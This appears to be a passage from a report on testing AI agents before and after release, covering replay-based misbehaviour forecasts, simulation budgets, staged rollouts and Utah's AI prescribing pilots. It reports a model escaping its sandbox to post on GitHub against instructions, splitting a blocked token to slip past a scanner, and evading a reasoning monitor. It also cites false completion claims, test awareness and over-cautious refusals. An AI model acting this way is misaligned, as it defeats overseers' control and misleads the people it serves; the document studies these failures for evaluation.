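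OpenAI has kept using the method but has published less about how later forecasts turned out. The GPT-5.6 system card says that OpenAI could not fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecast because the simulation had changed too much in the meantime. The company promised to prioritize such checks in future.

For GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT, OpenAI predicted about 30% fewer false claims of finished work and 10% less concealed uncertainty. It used a lenient significance test, which would count one in ten comparisons as a real change even if nothing had changed. For its own employees' coding work, OpenAI predicted that serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, would be more common than with GPT-5.5. Monitoring of real internal use found an increase of similar size. This is encouraging, but the prediction wasn't purely a forecast, because some of the replayed sessions came from employees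 already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's sessions and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, a fall of 53%. If the flags are independent, the 95% range for that fall is roughly 30% to 69%, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The monitor may be a bigger problem than chance. It judges misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning, and the same system card says Astra's reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information. Some of the fall could therefore come from misbehaviour that the monitor no longer detects. Astra also mentioned being tested in 9.6% of the replayed sessions, compared with 0.76% in the original ones. Excluding sessions where either model mentioned this made little difference, but this check would miss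 any suspicion the models didn't state.

### What one replayed answer misses

Williams and colleagues simulated several turns of a conversation and found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts. That was an early experiment, and its result may not apply to agents that work alone for days.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built for such work. Employees found failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. In one case, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted area meant to keep it off outside systems, and then published the results on GitHub. In another, a scanner blocked it from using an access token, so it split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later. A monitor that checks each step separately could pass every step.

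OpenAI paused access, added a monitor that follows the whole session, and replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. But the model does not always repeat its misbehaviour in a replay, partly because the reconstruction is imperfect. If nothing bad happens, the tester has to check whether the safeguard stopped the misbehaviour or the model never attempted it.

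Old conversations are also a poor guide to how people will use a model's new abilities, because people rarely ask a model for things it can't do. If the benefits office let its agent issue payments for the first time, last year's cases wouldn't show what claimants and managers would ask it to pay.

Detecting very rare failures would take more replays than anyone has run. OpenAI says its experiments can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays, and by the exposure formula, ruling out that rate would take 30 million replays without one. Williams and colleagues suggest importance sampling, which would include a larger share of risky conversations, but as in driving, it would miss dangers nobody had thought of.

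The search for unlisted misbehaviour has a similar limit. It found no new kind in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. The researchers conclude that there was probably none above a rate of about 3 in 100,000, but this assumes that their search never misses a behaviour that appears at least ten times. The evidence for this is weak. The search would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that behaviour was fairly common and was the only new one in the period.

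### What outsiders can check

Recent private conversations, which only the company has, give the best forecasts. Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered users free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their conversations.

The researchers replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat replays also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would get 50%. An outside auditor could use these predictions as a hint, but more than a third of them would be wrong.

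A companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), covered five OpenAI models. Calculator hacking appeared in GPT-5.1's answers to WildChat conversations at about its real rate, although the conversations were more than a year older than the model. But 95% of the forecasts were only within a factor of 11 of the real rate. In the six categories most closely connected to agents' work, such as lying about tools, errors were about 37 times larger than in the rest. This is unsurprising, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

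Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for dishonesty and similar misbehaviour from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew much more for concealed uncertainty, where the grader needs the reasoning to tell whether the model was uncertain.

Researchers can use public conversations to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the answers. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's testing tool, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure why. WildChat may reveal something about dangerous behaviour, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as inventing facts. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models, though an older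 OpenAI judge produced nearly the same ranking.

An outsider can use WildChat to make a forecast but can't check it, because the real rate after release is also private. OpenAI employees ran both studies and could check the WildChat forecasts only because they had the company's data. An auditor would need the company to publish the real rates or let someone independent run the grader on a sample of real conversations.

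### A forecast for the benefits office

Williams and colleagues argue that safety tests should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards, not just obstacle courses". The benefits office could apply this standard to its simulation by writing down, before it introduces a new version of its agent, how often it expects each kind of mistake, how caseworkers will recognise one, and which cases they will check and when. It would also record the current agent's error rates, because the simulation adds little if it predicts the new version's error rates no better than those do.

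Suppose the current agent wrongly refuses 40 in 10,000 claims in real use, and the simulation predicts 20 for the new version. Before concluding that the new version is better, the office should run the current agent through the same simulation. If the current agent also wrongly refuses 20 there, the simulated claimants are probably too easy to deal with, and the new version may be no better than the old one.

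After the launch, caseworkers would check a random sample of real decisions without knowing the forecast. A sample of 1,000 would contain about two wrongful refusals if the forecast was right and four if nothing had changed, too small a difference to show whether the forecast was right. A sample of 10,000 would usually be large enough. The office would also have to wait longer than OpenAI, which could grade an answer as soon as the model had written it, because some wrongful refusals are discovered only when a claimant appeals months later.

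Alcobaça and colleagues use Nubank's simulation of its customer service agent more modestly, to find faults before customers encounter them. It caught failed tool calls and a faulty software configuration. The bank still bases its release decisions on results with real customers. A simulation used this way doesn't have to predict a rate in real use, but the office then shouldn't quote the simulation's pass rate as evidence of how the agent will treat claimants.

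Some forecasts will never be scored because the situations they cover rarely occur in real use. The office may go years without a manager ordering improper refusals, so it can't check a prediction that the agent would resist 95% of such orders. Simulating the order can still show that the agent gives in, and the office can fix that before a real manager gives one.

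## Dividing a test budget between simulation and supervised real use

The benefits office can't learn everything it needs from simulated claimants, and it shouldn't hand real ones to an untried agent. It has to decide how much of its test budget to spend on each. It could proceed in six steps:

1. State the claim, including what counts as a failure and how often the office could tolerate one.
2. Work out how many real cases the claim needs.
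3. List the parts of the simulated office that could change whether the agent passes.
4. Pay for realism in those parts first.
5. Run some real cases through the simulator too, and compare the results.
6. Widen real use in stages, with conditions for stopping fixed in advance.

The office's figures below are invented.

### From a claim to a number of cases

Suppose the office wants to claim that its agent makes fewer than one serious error in 10,000 changes of income. A serious error is a wrong decision that would leave a household for a month or more without money it is owed. It counts even if a caseworker catches it, because the claim is about the agent.

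The office handles 100,000 such cases a year. Supervising a real case takes 12 minutes of a caseworker's time, which costs $10 at the $50 an hour assumed earlier. A simulated case costs $0.50 in model usage.

Under the exposure formula, supporting the claim takes 30,000 real cases without a serious error, which would cost $300,000 and take nearly four months. If one serious error occurs, the required number of cases rises to about 47,400. The office should plan for that possibility, because even an agent with half the tolerable error rate has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 cases without a serious error. An agent with a tenth of the tolerable rate has a 74% chance.

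### Which realism to buy first

Before paying for a better simulator, the office can ask caseworkers to edit 200 simulated cases by hand, improving one part at a time. It then counts how often the agent's result changes from pass to fail or the reverse:

| Improvement | Cost of the full version | Results changed, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Records with realistic gaps and contradictions | $6,000 | 15 |
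| Claimants who misunderstand questions or stop replying | $20,000 | 10 |
| Exact copies of the office's screens | $15,000 | 0 |

Better records cost $400 per changed result and better claimants cost $2,000, so the office would buy the records first and leave the screens as they are. It should repeat the comparison after each purchase because the parts interact. For example, an agent may handle a missing payslip well when the claimant sends another, but fail when the claimant refuses.

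If changing a part changes the result, that part matters, but the office still needs real cases to find out whether the new version is more accurate.

### Splitting the money

To check the simulator, the office runs the agent on real cases and on simulated copies of them. A hundred pairs would cost $1,050 and would be enough to distinguish a strong correlation from a weak one, provided each case produces a number, such as how many corrections the caseworker made. The 95% interval would be about 0.85 to 0.93 for a measured correlation of 0.9, and about 0.11 to 0.47 for one of 0.3.

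Luo and colleagues also derived the division of a fixed budget that gives the most precise estimate. Their result can be written as

simulated cases / real cases = ρ/√(1 − ρ²) × √(cost of a real case / cost of a simulated case)

where ρ is the correlation and the simulated cases include the copies of real ones. Here a real case costs 20 times as much as a simulated one. The office should therefore run about 9.2 simulated cases for each real one if ρ is 0.9, and 1.4 if ρ is 0.3. With $300,000 to spend, that gives:

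| Plan | Real cases | Simulated cases | Spent on simulation | Real cases needed for the same precision without simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation 0.9 | 20,500 | 189,500 | $94,800 | 73,900 |
| Correlation 0.3 | 28,000 | 39,400 | $19,700 | 28,800 |
| No simulation | 30,000 | 0 | $0 | 30,000 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the office would do slightly better to leave simulation out of the estimate, because the simulator would help only if it cost less than about $0.24 a case. At a correlation of 0.9, it would help if it cost up to $3.93 a case. That is less than the $4.83 per task reported for the financial analysts' test, so even a very good simulation may not pay for itself in this way if it is expensive.

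Research on other kinds of testing supports the same conclusion. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) divides a budget between cheap and expensive ratings of AI models, and finds that it is best to buy only expensive ratings when the cheap ones are too inaccurate. In one robot experiment in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), simulated and real results had a correlation of about −0.05, and running more simulations did not make the estimate any more precise.

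By the same arithmetic, the office could use a simulator with a correlation of 0.9 to match the precision of 30,000 real cases for about $122,000. Making the simulator realistic enough to raise the correlation from 0.3 to 0.9 is therefore worth up to $178,000 for a single evaluation, and more if the office reuses the simulator for later versions.

Testers who only want to choose between versions can spend less on the expensive tests. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) paired an expensive AI judge with one that cost about a sixteenth as much. Precision would have been greatest if the expensive judge had scored about 17% of the answers. It scored only 5%, but the study still ranked the systems with 94% accuracy, at a fourteenth of the cost of using the expensive judge throughout.

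All these divisions assume that the office knows the correlation. It won't know this for serious errors, because 20,500 real cases would contain only about two at the tolerable rate.

The office should therefore use the pairing method for common mistakes and count serious errors directly across 30,000 real cases. Simulation can still reduce serious errors by exposing faults before they affect claimants.

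### Why one in 10 million is out of reach

To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10 million cases, the office would need 30 million real cases without a failure, which would take 300 years at its pace and cost $300 million. Even if simulation were free and unlimited, and the office already knew that the correlation was 0.9, it would still need 19% of those cases, or 57 years' worth. But it would have to see failures to measure the correlation, and seeing ten would take about a thousand years.

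Simulating 30 million cases would cost only $15 million. But finding no failures would show only that the agent rarely fails in the simulator, and failures this rare may well come from situations that the simulator's designers left out.

The office can multiply the agent's error rate by the caseworkers' miss rate only if the two fail independently, and a misleading payslip could easily fool both. If they did fail independently, and the agent made a serious error once in 10,000 cases while a caseworker missed one such error in 1,000, only one case in 10 million should go wrong. To show that caseworkers miss so few errors, the office would also need them to catch 3,000 test errors without a single miss.

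Removing the agent's ability to do the harm is usually better. If the agent has no permission to stop a payment, the office can inspect and test the permissions system directly. The office then has to worry about faults in that system and about caseworkers who approve the agent's drafts without reading them.

### Staged release on the road

Robotaxi companies typically begin with a safety driver who can take over. They then send cars out without a driver, either empty or carrying employees, and later offer the public rides in a limited area. Under the European Commission's 2022 rules, a car approved to carry passengers or goods must similarly do so in a predefined area or on a predefined route.

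Supervised driving doesn't fully show what the car would do alone. When a safety driver brakes, nobody sees whether the car would have braked a moment later. The developer can estimate what would have happened by simulating the next few seconds. This is a good use of simulation because it starts from a real situation.

A developer might reduce supervision without good evidence that the system is ready, as Uber did before the fatal crash in Tempe. Developers also need to be able to return to an earlier stage, as Waymo did when it took its cars off American freeways after they repeatedly entered closed lanes.

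### Utah's AI prescribing pilots

Utah can temporarily waive a state rule so a company can test an AI product under supervision. On 5 October 2026, the start-up Nolla Health began using an AI there to issue new prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that doctors review the AI's recommendations for the first 100 patients before they go to a pharmacy.

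In the next stage, the AI issues prescriptions and doctors review them afterwards. This stage lasts until the 500th prescription according to Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, while KSL reports that it covers about 500 patients after the first 100. Doctors then check only samples. Becker's Hospital Review says they do this weekly, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes monthly samples of at least 10% of cases.

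The state's page also lists conditions for leaving the first stage. Two independent doctors must approve every prescription, they must agree with the AI at least 95% of the time, and the AI must not miss any "hard stops". These are rules that block a patient or send them to a human if, for example, they are pregnant or under 18.

A hundred patients provide little evidence about hard stops, because the AI can miss one only when a patient should trigger it. If ten of the 100 should trigger a hard stop and the AI catches all ten, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Simulating pregnant patients would be an easy way to get more evidence about hard stops, since the rule is clear and nobody is at risk.

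Three other companies, Doctronic, Legion Health and August AI, have pilots that only renew existing prescriptions. Legion's covers psychiatric drugs. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, doctors review the first 250 decisions in Legion's pilot before they are sent and must agree with more than 98% of them. Doctors then review the next 1,000 after they are sent and must agree with more than 99%. The first stage allows at most four disagreements. An AI that doctors disagreed with 3% of the time would still pass that stage about one time in eight, so the larger second stage is an important check.

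Doctronic's pilot covers about 190 common drugs. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a plan for doctors to check 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Utah later changed the real-time requirement to 250 prescriptions in each group of medications. This is an improvement because 250 spread evenly over 190 drugs would be fewer than two per drug.

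Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors were still reviewing every renewal after seven months, so the stages have held so far in at least one respect. In the first five months, doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. When the AI declined to renew, they considered it overly cautious 31% of the time.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the Doctronic pilot to be suspended. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a doctor was still reviewing every decision. That is a good answer for the first stage, but it doesn't cover the later ones. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review becomes occasional as such pilots advance.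 *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) calls the state's approach to regulation flawed.

### Supervisors who miss errors

A supervised trial counts only the errors that supervisors notice. If the office's caseworkers miss 30% of serious errors, 30,000 cases with no detected serious errors support only the claim that such errors occur in fewer than one in 7,000 cases. The office would need about 42,900 such cases to support its original claim. Caseworkers may also pay less attention as the agent improves, since someone who has approved 2,000 good drafts in a row has little reason to expect a bad one.

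The office can measure this by adding invented cases with known errors to the caseworkers' queue. If caseworkers miss the errors in 30 of 100 such cases, the true miss rate is probably between 22% and 40%. The office can also have some caseworkers decide a case before they see the agent's draft, which takes longer but prevents the draft from influencing them.

A second reviewer helps, though experts often disagree. In Doctronic's trial, a second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had not approved, and usually disagreed with the first doctor's request for more information. At least one of the two doctors accepted 97% of the AI's recommended renewals. The 91% agreement rate therefore reflects differences between doctors as well as possible mistakes by the AI. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and the state has started an independent review.

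### People who did not agree to take part

Nolla's patients sign up, pay $4.99 for a subscription and can ask for a human doctor at any time. A pedestrian can't opt out of encountering a robotaxi, and a claimant who needs money for rent has no other benefits office to go to. Claimants' consent is only meaningful if those who choose a human caseworker don't have to wait longer.

Results from a voluntary trial may not apply to other claimants, because people who agree to deal with an agent may be more confident with forms or more fluent in the office's language. Even after a good result, the office would have to extend the trial to other claimants cautiously.

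Supporters of real trials can reply that human drivers and caseworkers also make mistakes, so delay harms people too. That argument is strong for Waymo, which has a long record of fewer injuries than human drivers. A new agent has no such record, so its developer can't yet know that using it would prevent harm.

Shadow operation avoids much of the problem. The agent drafts decisions on real cases as they arrive, but nobody acts on the drafts. Caseworkers handle the cases as usual, and the office then compares their decisions with the agent's. The agent has read-only access, so it can't change a record or send a letter. The office has to enforce this through permissions, because an instruction alone won't stop an agent that misunderstands its situation.

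Like open-loop driving tests, shadow operation can't show how people would respond to the agent. If the agent's next step is to ask a claimant for a missing payslip, the trial has to stop there or continue with a simulated reply. Some ethical concerns also remain, since the agent still reads confidential files.

### Harm that cannot be undone

A doctor can stop an unsuitable acne cream, but a family that loses its home after a wrongful refusal may not get it back, even if the office later pays everything it owes.

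Utah requires more evidence when the possible harm is greater and harder to reverse. Its prescribing pilots exclude controlled drugs and emergency care, and Nolla's AI can't prescribe oral medicines. The benefits office could apply the same principle by letting the agent approve routine increases while people decide all refusals and cuts. Overpayments can still harm a household if the office demands the money back after the household has spent it, but the office can choose to write off its own mistakes.

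The office can also delay the effect of an adverse decision. If payments continue for 14 days after a caseworker approves a refusal, a second person can review it before the claimant loses money. Some situations should be tested only in simulation, however useful a real trial would be. For example, nobody should give an agent a real order to refuse eligible claimants just to see what it does.

### A staged plan for the office

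The office could combine these safeguards in a plan like this one:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Cases | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | Read files and draft decisions that nobody uses | 2,000 | Caseworkers compare every draft with the actual decision |
| Full review | Draft decisions and letters | 10,000 | A caseworker approves each one first |
| Later review | Approve routine increases | 20,000 | Caseworkers check every increase within a week and still approve refusals and cuts first |
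| Sampling | The same | Ongoing | Caseworkers check a random 10% of increases and every complaint, and still approve refusals and cuts first |

The second and third stages provide the 30,000 cases. One serious error sends the agent back to full review until engineers find the cause, and a major change to its software sends it back to shadow operation. Even a good agent, with a tenth of the tolerable error rate, would have about a 26% chance of being sent back to full review within 30,000 cases. The office must keep enough caseworkers to resume full review, or the rule will be too expensive to follow.

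Evidence accumulates much more slowly once the office checks only a sample of cases. If all 100,000 cases a year were routine increases, a 10% sample would take three years to reach 30,000 checks. The office can learn more from the same staff time by checking some cases more often than others. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes software that sends people more of the cases in which the automatic scores are least certain, then weights the results to correct for the uneven selection. The office should also keep some random checks, in case the agent is confidently wrong.

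### Reporting after release

Part 5 of Annex III to the European Commission's 2022 driving rules requires manufacturers to report problems on three timescales:

| Deadline | What the manufacturer reports |
|---|---|
| Without delay | A collision during automated driving that causes an injury needing medical help, an airbag deployment or damage above a threshold |
| One month | The same collisions, driving outside the operational design domain, failure to reach a safe stop when necessary, and changes made to fix a newly discovered, serious safety problem |
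| Every year | All of these as totals per hour or kilometre, along with cybersecurity problems, user errors, maintenance faults and other listed events |

The yearly report must also show that the car's performance is consistent with the assessment made before it went on sale. That makes the earlier assessment something like a forecast, which the authorities can check against real use. They can also request the data behind the report.

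The one-month category matters for failures that don't cause a crash. Under these rules, Waymo would not have had to report its school bus incidents immediately, but it probably would have had to report its software fix within a month.

Utah imposes comparable duties on the companies in its clinical pilots. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, they submit monthly safety summaries and quarterly operational reports, including data on how often doctors agree with the AI. They must report a severe adverse event or critical system failure within 24 hours, and human doctors then go back to reviewing every case.

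For a benefits agent, the closest equivalent is in the EU's AI Act, which was adopted in 2024 and takes effect in stages. The Act classes AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning about them. The definition of a serious incident centres on serious harm and breaches of fundamental rights, so a provider might never have to report a long series of small underpayments.

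The office could publish those itself, along with the number of cases checked and the error rate it had forecast. With the number of cases, outsiders could calculate a failure rate, which they can't do from Waymo's recall filings.
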